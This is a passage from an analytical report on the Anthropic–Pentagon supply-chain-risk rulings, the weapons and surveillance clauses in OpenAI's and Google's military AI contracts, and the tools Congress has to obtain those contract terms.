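The two courts' decisions are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. Lin had to find a risk that an "adversary" might "subvert" a system, while the D.C. Circuit needed only a risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. Some of the errors Lin identified, such as the failure to discuss milder measures in the letters to Congress, also violated requirements specific to § 3252 and its regulations.

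The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin judged a larger set of actions, including Trump's description of Anthropic's staff as "Leftwing nut jobs" and Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from every military contractor. The D.C. Circuit judged only the exclusion under § 4713. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day, relying largely on the same memorandum by Michael. Lin decided that he was punishing a critic, while the D.C. Circuit decided that he was dropping a supplier who would not accept his terms. Neither court has to follow the other, because Lin's decisions go to the Ninth Circuit on appeal.

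The § 4713 exclusion remains in force for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts and out of subcontracts for its work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the panel delayed its decision, but the delay would not restore Anthropic's position because no court had ever suspended the exclusion.

Lin's judgment still protects Anthropic outside military work. It sets aside the § 3252 designation and entitles Anthropic to an order stopping agencies from carrying out Trump's directive. A civilian agency can therefore buy Claude, and a defence contractor can use it for civilian customers without breaking Hegseth's February ban. Neither court ordered the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic or told Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier,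 and the D.C. Circuit added that it may also stop its contractors from using Anthropic for military work.

### What the ruling means for other contractors

CCIA, which had already joined the brief that TechNet and two other trade groups filed for Anthropic, published its criticism of the September decision on 2 October. Its lawyer Burke Kappler argued that the majority had turned a protection against malicious foreign espionage into a potential means of coercing suppliers. Kappler is concerned that a contractor can now face a national security finding over licence terms that it negotiated openly.

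A company might sell satellite images through software that will not display the locations of refugee camps. Because it controls how the product works and declines to allow a use, it seems to meet both of the majority's dictionary definitions, regardless of its humanitarian motive. Before excluding the company, the Pentagon would still have to find in writing that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available. But if courts defer to the Pentagon on those findings too, the company would have to negotiate knowing that if it refused, it could lose every subcontract for military work, not just the sale under discussion.

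Eastman (2026) defended the appeals court's ruling in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. In Eastman's reading, the ruling's central point is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic never claimed otherwise, so this argument better supports ending a contract than finding that the company is a security risk.

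A better defence is the Pentagon's point that cancelling its own contract would have left Claude in other contractors' products. Lin suggested that ordinary procurement rules could deal with this, pointing to a regulation that generally stops contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to a company the government has barred. But the regulation exempts commercial products sold off the shelf, and the standard version of Claude may well be one. If so, the Pentagon could not easily keep Claude out of other contractors' products without § 4713.

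The ruling may also be narrower than CCIA fears. The majority relied on restrictions built into the software, on actual refusals and on a disagreement during a military operation. A supplier that uses only a contractual ban, and has no control over how its product behaves, could argue that its case is different. But Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare was also purely contractual for military users, so later courts will have to decide whether its trained refusals or its contract terms mattered more. Until then, suppliers who want to limit the use of their products will probably assume that a contractual ban alone could make them a supply-chain risk.

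### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision in a rehearing en banc. The case was still open in mid-November, according to a case summary.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear Anthropic's case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings favouring the executive. These cases are encouraging for Anthropic, but they do not show how often such requests fail, and full-court rehearings are rare. The split between the judges and the breadth of the majority's definition are better reasons to expect a rehearing here.

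The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction has been waiting in the Ninth Circuit because both sides asked that court to pause until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The D.C. Circuit's September decision removed that original reason for the delay. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about free speech and the D.C. Circuit kept its ruling, the two appeals courts would have given opposite accounts of why Hegseth acted. The Supreme Court often takes cases to resolve conflicts between appeals courts, though it might see this one as a disagreement about the facts.

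## Whether contract terms limit autonomous weapons and surveillance

The courts ruled on how the Pentagon may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, but the terms that other suppliers accepted are mostly secret. OpenAI published two paragraphs of the agreement it reached in late February 2026. After public criticism, it negotiated two more sentences and published them on 2 March. Contract papers that The Intercept obtained add some detail, and journalists have reported a few lines of Google's agreement.

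A single example can test all of these terms. An army unit wants an AI agent to watch video from several drones, identify enemy vehicles and rank them by importance. At first, an officer picks a vehicle from the list and an armed drone attacks it. Later, the unit removes the officer from the process to save time, and the drone attacks whichever vehicle the agent ranks first. The system is now an autonomous weapon, and whether the supplier has grounds to object depends on the contract terms.

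### OpenAI's clause on weapons

OpenAI's agreement begins by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the phrases added after "all lawful purposes" limit very little, because operational requirements are whatever the Pentagon needs and the military can write its own protocols.

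OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". While an officer picks each target, the system directs nothing independently, so the restriction does not apply. If the unit removes the officer, OpenAI would have to find a rule that requires human control at that point. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before a drone takes off. If senior officials have approved the weapon, OpenAI would struggle to show a breach.

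The restriction would have some effect if the rules of engagement for that operation required an officer to approve every strike. Striking without that approval would then break the contract as well as the military's own orders. But the military also writes the rules of engagement, and could change them first. The rest of the sentence, on other "high-stakes decisions", has the same limit, because it covers only decisions that existing rules require a human to approve.

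Several lawyers came to similar conclusions within days. Howard and Versweyveld quote Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who wrote that the only real restriction beyond the law was the Pentagon's own policy, which it can change whenever it wants. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, said the wording after "all lawful use" was "not really operative except as window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed.

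OpenAI never relied on the contract alone. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) that the "true test of this deal is not the contract language" but the safeguards and monitoring that the company builds. But OpenAI has sometimes described the contract as stricter than the published text. In September its spokesperson, Nate Evans, told Biddle that the signed agreement reflected a ban on using OpenAI's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". He did not mention the exception for cases where no rule requires human control. Either an unpublished clause contains a broader ban or Evans left out the exception.

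### What happens if the Pentagon changes its policy

The last sentence of the weapons paragraph cites the Directive by its date, 25 January 2023, and provides that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "must undergo rigorous verification, validation, and testing". OpenAI says that because the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, the Pentagon must keep to those standards even if it later changes them. Katrina Mulligan, who runs the company's national security partnerships, was asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at signing or the law when the Pentagon acts. She replied that "we intended it to mean" the law at signing.

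Howard and Versweyveld think the contract fails to do this. They read the testing sentence as only describing the Directive, without creating a duty under the contract. They also point out that lawyers who want to fix the law at a certain date use an explicit "freezing clause", and that OpenAI published none. Their argument is strong for the restriction on autonomous weapons, which refers to "Department policy" without a date. It is weaker for the testing sentence, since "must" usually expresses a duty and a dated reference normally means that version of a document.

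They also rely on more than a century of Supreme Court decisions. In 1911, for example, the Court let a railroad stop honouring the lifetime free passes it had promised an injured couple, because Congress had since banned free passes. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) concerned savings institutions that had taken over failing competitors. The institutions' promise to obey "applicable statutes" also covered later statutes.

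These cases show that a contract cannot stop Congress from changing the law. They are less relevant to the situation that worries OpenAI's critics, in which the Pentagon relaxes a rule and then uses AI more freely. A customer can promise to do less than the law allows without restricting Congress, as the Pentagon did when it accepted Anthropic's original terms. The government also lost *Winstar*. Congress could change the rules, but the institutions could claim damages for the broken promise. A clearly written limit could therefore bind the Pentagon, at least by making it pay damages for a breach, so the main weakness is OpenAI's wording.

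The question took on practical consequences in June, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive. If OpenAI is right, the Pentagon must still test the drone system to the 2023 standard, but if Howard and Versweyveld are right, the testing requirement changes with the Directive. The unit could remove the officer in either case, because the 2023 version already permits autonomous weapons.

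### The surveillance clauses and the March amendment

OpenAI published more contract language about surveillance than about weapons. The table lists the clauses in order. A "U.S. person" is roughly a citizen or permanent resident. Executive Order 12333 contains the president's general rules for intelligence agencies.

| Clause | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| February: in intelligence work, handling of private information "will comply with" the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives | What those rules already forbid | The president can change the order, and the Pentagon can change its directives |
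| February: no "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | Monitoring without any limits | Monitoring within some limits, and perhaps the use of purchased data, if that is not "private" |
| February: no domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law" | Police work that the law already bars the military from doing | Exceptions made by Congress, such as the Insurrection Act |
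| March: the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of nationals or other U.S. persons | Deliberate surveillance | Information about Americans that turns up in a search for someone else |
| March: the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired data | Deliberate tracking with purchased data | How much searching counts as tracking or monitoring |

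The February clauses did not mention purchased data. When critics asked Barak which clause prevented the Pentagon from analysing such data in bulk, he could not name one, according to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. He said both sides' legal teams read the contract as prohibiting this. The March amendment put at least part of that interpretation in writing. Bullock, who had dismissed the earlier wording, thought the amendment's surveillance terms looked like a significant improvement.

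The main objection to the amendment concerns the word "intentionally". For example, an analyst might use a model to search purchased phone location data for the contacts of a suspected foreign agent in Houston. The model might return the names of 300 people who were often near the suspect, most of them Americans with no connection to the case. Because the analyst was looking for a foreigner's contacts, the Pentagon could say that any surveillance of these Americans was incidental.

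Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, expects disputes of this kind. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she argues that without a definition of domestic surveillance that covers foreseeable by-products, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition". Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) reached much the same conclusion. LASST argues that "intentional" and "deliberate" leave the government a lot of room, especially for the incidental collection and analysis of Americans' data, and expects the government to use that room because it has done so before. Government lawyers once persuaded a secret court that the phone records of almost everyone in the country were "relevant" to terrorism investigations.

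The opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", is also ambiguous. It could mean that the ban applies in addition to those laws, or that any surveillance those laws allow is acceptable. Tillipman thinks the agreement's structure favours the second reading, because its limits are defined by authorities that the Pentagon itself interprets. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that did not depend on those authorities.

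Carson argued that the last sentence records what the Pentagon "understands" instead of simply prohibiting something, and that "tracking" and "monitoring" might cover only activity that continues over time. If so, a single request for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a flight to New York might not count. A court could well reject these arguments, but OpenAI would have to risk a lawsuit to find out.

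OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Tech Policy Press inferred the opposite from Hegseth's dispute with Anthropic. It argued that if the government insists on being allowed every lawful use and rejects a ban on mass surveillance, it must think some mass surveillance is lawful. The two sides may mean different things by "mass surveillance", which the published clauses do not define.

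The promise that the National Security Agency (NSA) and similar agencies would need a separate agreement appears only in OpenAI's announcement, which quoted no clause to that effect, and Carson doubted that one existed. It is also unclear which agencies the promise covers. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, when it made the announcement. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, but it has worked so closely with the NSA that one officer, Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, led both.

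### Enforcing the terms

OpenAI says it can terminate the contract if a military unit uses the system without an officer's oversight, in breach of the Pentagon's rules. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, points out that by the time a supplier terminates, the military has already used the system. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money later.

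OpenAI's agreement is probably an "other transaction", a flexible agreement outside most procurement rules, rather than an ordinary federal contract. Much of the reporting describes these deals that way, and Anthropic's 2025 award took that form. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes OpenAI's classified terms as an update of the company's 2025 prototype deal, which suggests that they took the same form. In such an agreement, each side has only the dispute and termination rights it negotiated, and OpenAI has not published those terms.

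To enforce a limit, a supplier also has to know how its tools were used. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike that hit a school in Iran, he said he did not know. OpenAI is better placed because requests go through its own safety software, which might block the agent's rankings once the officer is gone. But if the Pentagon's lawyers consider the weapon lawful, they could argue that blocking it breaks OpenAI's promise to allow all lawful purposes. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the software, though this does not appear in the clauses it published.

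In his January strategy, Hegseth called for models free from policies that limit lawful military uses, which suggests how the Pentagon would answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also said at least one competitor, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. So OpenAI's control over its software may depend as much on the quality of its models as on the contract. If a competitor's model is nearly as good and refuses less, the Pentagon has less reason to put up with the blocking.

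The government has proposed extending its position to civilian agencies. A draft clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, would stop AI systems from refusing to produce data or analysis because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". This wording addresses refusals directly, unlike "all lawful purposes".

### What the contract papers show

LASST also helped The Intercept bring the lawsuit that obtained its contract documents. These documents come from the four July 2025 agreements and later amendments, and show that the companies were advising the Pentagon as well as supplying models.

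All four agreements have an "information sharing" provision. Under it, the Pentagon could give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would describe how their models performed, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and forecast what later models might do. Their engineers and policy experts would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google was also to brief the military on how adversaries use AI and to run seminars on responsible AI use.

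According to the papers, this exchange would help refine the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". In the drone unit's case, a developer could receive aerial images, measure how often its model mistakes a bus for a missile carrier, and improve the next version. This work would be equally useful whether or not an officer chose the targets.

The passages that Biddle quotes do not mention AI agents, although the Pentagon had announced the awards as a project to develop them. Google said at the time that its part would help spread agentic AI across the department's "enterprise systems", a term that usually means office and business software. Any details on military agents may be in the lists of products the companies had to deliver. These lists grew as the Pentagon amended the contracts, but the government redacted the descriptions of the new items, citing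 military secrecy and business confidentiality.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told Biddle that the references to autonomous systems cast doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. The term "autonomous systems" is too general to show that either company agreed to build autonomous weapons, since it can describe an unarmed cargo drone or a program that defends a computer network. But a developer that helps the military with autonomous systems and objects only to certain weapons needs a contract that precisely distinguishes those weapons from other systems.

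The papers also ask the companies to predict the risks of their future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objects that this lets companies judge the dangers of their own products, and would prefer independent assessors. The Pentagon has good reason to consult the people who trained a model, but those people also have an interest in selling the Pentagon their next model.

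OpenAI's 27 February amendment extended its work to classified networks. Its engineers would join military units to help government employees install and use the system. They could also go to "warfighting support settings" such as the combatant commands, which run operations in the field. OpenAI had presented these engineers as a safeguard, and they might well notice that the drone unit had removed the officer. But their job under the contract is to make the system useful to that unit, so they would have to decide when to stop helping and report it.

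The same amendment has a "System Oversight" section, which could explain what the engineers may inspect and whom they may tell, but the government redacted all of it. Biddle found no such section in the papers on Google and xAI, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, where one would be more likely to appear. The amendment also predates the March wording on surveillance by three days, so it cannot show whether the signed contract includes that wording. On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited a report that the parties had not yet formally signed the revised agreement.

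### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

One version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, would have committed the company to testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are designed for national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003 that day.

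OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. Evans said the released document was an early Pentagon draft and that the department removed the wording after the company objected. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in "any active" contract with OpenAI.

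The papers therefore show what the Pentagon asked for but not what OpenAI accepted. If the government released a draft by mistake, that would explain the lawyer's reversal. OpenAI's denial covers both past and active contracts. The correct version could settle the matter, but the government redacted the text under the same heading on mission models in the 27 February contract, so outsiders cannot check what replaced the phrase.

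Whether a low refusal rate is dangerous depends on which refusals the company removes. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a military analyst could do little with a model that stopped whenever a report described an attack. OpenAI could train a model to rank vehicles for an officer and still have it decline to send orders to a weapon. But a contract that rewards a low overall rate would give the developer a reason to remove both kinds of refusal. Khlaaf thinks a low refusal rate probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used".

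At the same time, the Pentagon was seeking broad terms for less sensitive work. On 9 February, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses" there too, and that OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment.

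### Google's terms and the May agreements

The Information revealed Google's classified agreement in late April. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the agreement's main restriction, that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The clause expressly includes "target selection", so unlike OpenAI's published clause, it covers the drone unit's list while an officer is still choosing from it. An officer who approved a hundred targets in a minute might not be exercising appropriate oversight.

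But Google can do little about a breach. The agreement gives it no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and reportedly requires it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. If Google's filter blocked the agent after the unit removed the officer, the Pentagon could ask Google to change the filter. OpenAI says it decides whether to change its own filters. Google's "should not" is also weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's March amendment, and the word "appropriate" makes the standard as flexible as the Directive's.

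Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google's spokesperson told The Decoder that the Pentagon deal extended an agreement from November, and that the company still opposed the use of AI for autonomous weapons or surveillance without appropriate human oversight.

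Three days after the reports about Google, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use", a phrase it did not define. The phrase resembles the "any lawful use" that Hegseth demanded in January, but lacks "any" or "all". "Operational" might exclude some uses, or it might only mean that the military will use the models in real missions. The announcement for Oracle (2026) has just "lawful use", so the difference may only reflect drafting. The Pentagon also wrote that it needs developers who "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities", which fits poorly with limits set by a supplier.

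If the contracts require only that use be lawful, the drone unit doesn't need a supplier's permission to operate without the officer. It still needs the Pentagon's own approvals and must comply with the laws of war and any rules Congress adds. It is unclear whether the May agreements kept or replaced OpenAI's and Google's earlier restrictions, because neither the companies nor the Pentagon published the texts, which Warren has demanded. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) says only that the newer deals "appear to" give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models.

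More than one contract may also apply to the same system. Tillipman explains that when another company builds a developer's model into its own product, a separate commercial agreement between the two may govern how the model is used. The drone unit might get its agent from a weapons manufacturer that licenses a model from one of the eight companies and runs it on another's cloud. In that case, the developer's agreement with the Pentagon might not cover the drone.

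## What legislators can find out

The Pentagon has kept most of its contract terms from the public, and members of Congress have asked to see them. Senator Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, has been the most persistent. She cannot make the Pentagon or a company answer her, because she is a Democrat and Republicans control both chambers.

### What each instrument can do

*Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) surveys the tools available to the party with fewer seats. The table draws on it and on the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024). A committee's ranking member is its most senior member from the minority party.

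| Instrument | Can a minority member use it alone? | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Yes | None in law |
| Committee hearing | No, but minority members can question witnesses and have a limited right to invite their own | Puts officials on the record |
| Subpoena | No, but a committee member can ask for a vote on one | Legally binding, though enforcement usually needs a vote of the whole chamber |
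| Required report or notification | Nobody has to ask once the law exists | Binding, but covers only what the law lists |
| Audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Can request one | GAO can demand an agency's records and sue for them |
| Inspector general's inquiry | Can request one | The inspector general decides whether to investigate |

A letter has no legal force even if a committee chair signs it, though recipients know that a chair may follow up with a subpoena. In 2017 the Department of Justice advised that agencies could choose whether to answer individual members. Chuck Grassley, then the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected and held up the confirmation of President Trump's nominee to lead the office that wrote the opinion. The White House then promised in writing to use its "best efforts" to answer members of both parties. The department later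 softened its opinion but still opposed any duty to answer that a court could enforce. A Democratic senator could try the same tactic with a Pentagon nominee today, although a determined majority can eventually confirm the nominee.

Subpoenas are harder for the minority to obtain. Almost every House committee lets its chair issue them alone, while most Senate committees require the chair to get the ranking member's consent. A minority member can still win a committee vote if enough of the majority agree or stay away. In July 2025 Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, persuaded a House subcommittee to subpoena the Justice Department's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The vote was eight to two, with the Republican chair opposed.

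House members could once force a vote with a resolution of inquiry, which seeks information from the president or an agency. In spring 2025 Democrats used such resolutions to ask about Hegseth's discussion of strikes on Yemen in Signal group chats. The Republican majority responded by suspending the deadline for action on all resolutions of inquiry, and it has since extended the suspension through the current Congress. Democrats had also limited the use of these resolutions in 2021, when they controlled the House.

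Under a 1928 law, five members of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee can also demand "any information" from an agency on matters within the committee's remit, without the chair's agreement. Seven members of the House Oversight Committee have the same right, but since 2023 House rules have required the chair to be one of them. Five Democrats on the Senate committee could therefore demand the AI contracts if they could show that military procurement falls within its remit, but they might wait a long time. House Democrats used the law in 2017 to seek records about Trump's lease of a government building for his Washington hotel, and the dispute ended only in 2023, after the Biden administration had handed over most of the records. The Supreme Court then vacated the appeals court ruling that had let the members sue.

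A GAO audit is probably the best of these tools for a minority member who wants to know how the Pentagon tests and uses AI. GAO works for Congress, and its auditors can read an agency's records instead of relying on its written answers. GAO gives requests from ranking members the same priority as those from chairs, so a request from Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, would rank above one from Warren alone. If Hegseth refused to hand over records, GAO could write to him formally, wait 20 days, report the refusal to the president and Congress, and then go to court. A judge dismissed GAO's only such lawsuit in 2002, but a 2017 law confirmed that GAO can sue. It is unclear whether GAO is auditing the AI contracts.

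### The March letters to Hegseth and Altman

Senator Warren began asking about military AI before the Anthropic dispute. According to DefenseScoop, she sent Hegseth dozens of questions about xAI's contract in September 2025 and asked for answers by 24 September. On 16 March 2026 she wrote again about the Pentagon's decision to let xAI's Grok into classified systems, reportedly despite concerns at the National Security Agency and elsewhere. Her office published that letter in *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026).

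A week later, on 23 March, Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth and Altman and set a deadline of 6 April. Her office's press release, *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon's Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (2026), called this an investigation, but neither chamber's rules let an individual member open an official one.

She asked Hegseth what milder measures he had considered before designating Anthropic, what evidence he had, and whether the military had used Claude in Iran after the designation. She also asked how the Pentagon decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate", whether it uses AI without human oversight, and how it checks targeting information produced by AI. She requested the full terms the Pentagon had offered to Anthropic and OpenAI, and any draft decisions on using the Defense Production Act against an AI developer.

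The nine questions to Altman were mostly about the wording and enforcement of OpenAI's contract. Warren asked for the signed agreement and for the laws that, in OpenAI's view, would allow domestic surveillance. She also asked about the weakest part of the surveillance clause, which is whether OpenAI counts a search as "deliberate" if the Pentagon collected the Americans' data incidentally, stored it and searched it later. A yes would have made the clause a real limit on the Pentagon's searches of purchased data, while a no would have confirmed what the clause's critics suspected. Warren also asked how OpenAI would discover that the Pentagon had crossed a red line, and whether it would then cut off access.

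No public reply from Hegseth or Altman has surfaced. In July Warren complained that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" wording, despite earlier requests from Congress. Lawsuits have produced some answers. The California court found nothing in the government's file about which milder measures Hegseth had considered, and a freedom-of-information lawsuit produced the contract papers that Biddle described. Anthropic's suit allowed a judge to order the government to explain itself, which Warren could not do by writing a letter.

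### The July letters

On 6 July Warren sent Hegseth ten more questions about the May agreements and gave him until 20 July to reply. She asked for the full text of all eight contracts and an explanation of any differences between them. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies terms it had refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. Two questions were about how the Pentagon chooses a model for a particular task and what tests it runs to compare suppliers. The answers would be useful even to a senator who supports "any lawful use", because a lawful operation can still fail if the model is bad at the task.

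One of Warren's questions was whether the Pentagon planned to modify Directive 3000.09, but President Trump had ordered it to do so a month earlier. She would have learned more by asking which safeguards the Pentagon intended to change.

On the same day, Warren (2026) sent 11 questions to the heads of Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, with answers also due on 20 July. OpenAI was the only one of the eight suppliers she left out, and she had asked it many of the same questions in March. She asked each company to provide its signed agreement, name the products it was supplying, and explain what it understood "lawful operational use" to permit. She also asked whether the agreements covered the Pentagon's intelligence agencies and whether they barred the use of AI to support immigration enforcement.

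No public reply to the July letters has surfaced either.

### What company staff can see and stop

The last two questions to the companies are about whether a supplier could notice and prevent a forbidden use. Warren asked what the companies' cleared staff can see of "the queries being run, the data being processed, and the outputs being generated" on classified networks. A security clearance alone does not give someone access to every secret at that level, because the Pentagon divides sensitive programmes into compartments and admits only people who need to know about them.

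Suppose a Google engineer with a clearance helps an army unit install a model that ranks enemy vehicles. The engineer may see that the software is running and how often it crashes, but not the drone video or the list of vehicles. Even with the list, the engineer might not know whether an officer chooses from it or a drone attacks the first entry. To notice if the officer were taken out of the decision, the engineer would need to see how the whole system works, including the part another contractor built.

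The answers would also mean different things for different companies. Nvidia or Amazon Web Services could truthfully say that its staff see no queries, which would be normal for a company that supplies only hardware or hosting. The same answer from Google, which has said it opposes certain uses of its model, would mean that Google relies on the Pentagon to report its own violations.

In her final question, Warren asked whether safety and alignment researchers must be "in the loop" before any Pentagon use, or whether the company may learn of a use only afterwards. She also asked whether the company could prevent or end a particular use if those researchers thought it crossed a red line.

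Approval before "any" use is impossible if the word is taken literally. The Pentagon said in May that staff had entered tens of millions of prompts into its internal AI platform in five months. No research team could review each one. A company could realistically review new categories of use, such as the first time a unit connects a model to armed drones. If the company learned of a use only afterwards, it could still object to the next operation, but it could not undo a strike.

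The power to stop a single use matters because cancelling a whole contract is drastic. If Google found that one unit had removed the officer, it might hesitate to cut off thousands of analysts doing ordinary work. A right to block only that unit's system would be easier to use, which would make it a more credible threat. Under its reported terms, Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions, so it probably could not block the unit if the Pentagon had approved the weapon.

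Companies had good reasons not to answer. A company that said it could stop a military use would be claiming the sort of power that Hegseth had accused Anthropic of seeking, while the Pentagon was still defending Anthropic's designation in court. If it said it could not, it would upset employees who had asked for limits. Warren could not force a reply, so the companies lost little by staying silent.

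### The awards to Reflection and xAI

Warren also asked Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not released a model to the public, and by what criteria. The Pentagon could have tested an unreleased model privately, but it has published no results. She also asked whether any official had communicated about the award with Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, or his representatives. Her letter presents no evidence of such contact. She put these questions only to Hegseth, although Reflection's chief executive was among the seven company heads she wrote to that day.

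In August, Senator Warren and three other Democrats turned to the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, an internal watchdog who can investigate without a committee's approval. They asked him to review awards to companies with ties to the Trump family. Their letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026) lists 14 areas of particular concern, which include xAI but not Reflection.

According to the letter, the Pentagon unexpectedly added xAI to its July 2025 awards while Emil Michael held a stake in the company worth between $500,000 and $1 million. He later sold the stake for a $24 million profit. Michael went on to lead the negotiations with Anthropic, one of xAI's competitors. The letter does not show that he influenced the award to xAI. An inspector general would be well placed to find out whether he did, because the relevant emails are inside the department.

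The four Democrats had reason to doubt that Moring would grant their request. They said he had already declined to investigate four other matters that members had raised, including the Pentagon's role in acquiring a Qatari jet for the president. It is unclear whether he agreed to investigate this one.

The Pentagon sometimes answers legislators' letters. In March an assistant secretary replied to a January letter from Warren and two colleagues about contracts and loans for companies with links to Donald Trump Jr. The assistant secretary wrote that the office making the loans was "committed to upholding the highest ethical standards", but the senators said the reply gave little explanation of how the office made its decisions. A reply to the AI letters might have explained just as little.

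### The call for hearings

On 26 February, the day before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, the government watchdog Common Cause (2026), the Alliance for Secure AI and the libertarian group Young Americans for Liberty wrote to the leaders of five congressional committees. They asked the committees to summon Hegseth to testify and to request documents from the Pentagon and the four original developers. They also asked for a recurring report on the AI in classified systems, the usage policies that apply to it, and how the Pentagon ensures compliance with the Fourth Amendment and Directive 3000.09.

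The letter says the Directive requires "meaningful human control", but the actual standard, "appropriate" human judgment, is less strict. If the committees had called Hegseth on the letter's premise, he could have corrected that error and avoided the harder question of what he considers appropriate.

The committees' first reactions were cautious or came from Democrats. Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* reports that, according to a staffer, the House Armed Services Committee was tracking the dispute but had not taken a position. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he was "deeply disturbed" and called for binding rules. Coons urged "every Republican who believes in free enterprise" to speak out. It is unclear whether any of the five committees later held a hearing on the dispute itself.

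A minority member can sometimes question military officials without a special hearing. *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, reports that in April she questioned the head of Special Operations Command about brain injuries among troops in the Iran war. She or a colleague could question a commander about AI targeting in the same way. But a witness can promise to answer later in writing, and the chair decides whether to press for the answer.

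Individual senators also wrote to Hegseth. In a letter of 27 February, Senators Markey and Chris Van Hollen, both Democrats, demanded that the Pentagon end its "coercive campaign" against Anthropic (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They had received "practically no answers" to earlier letters about surveillance technology at the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, so Hegseth's department was evidently not the only one to ignore such letters.

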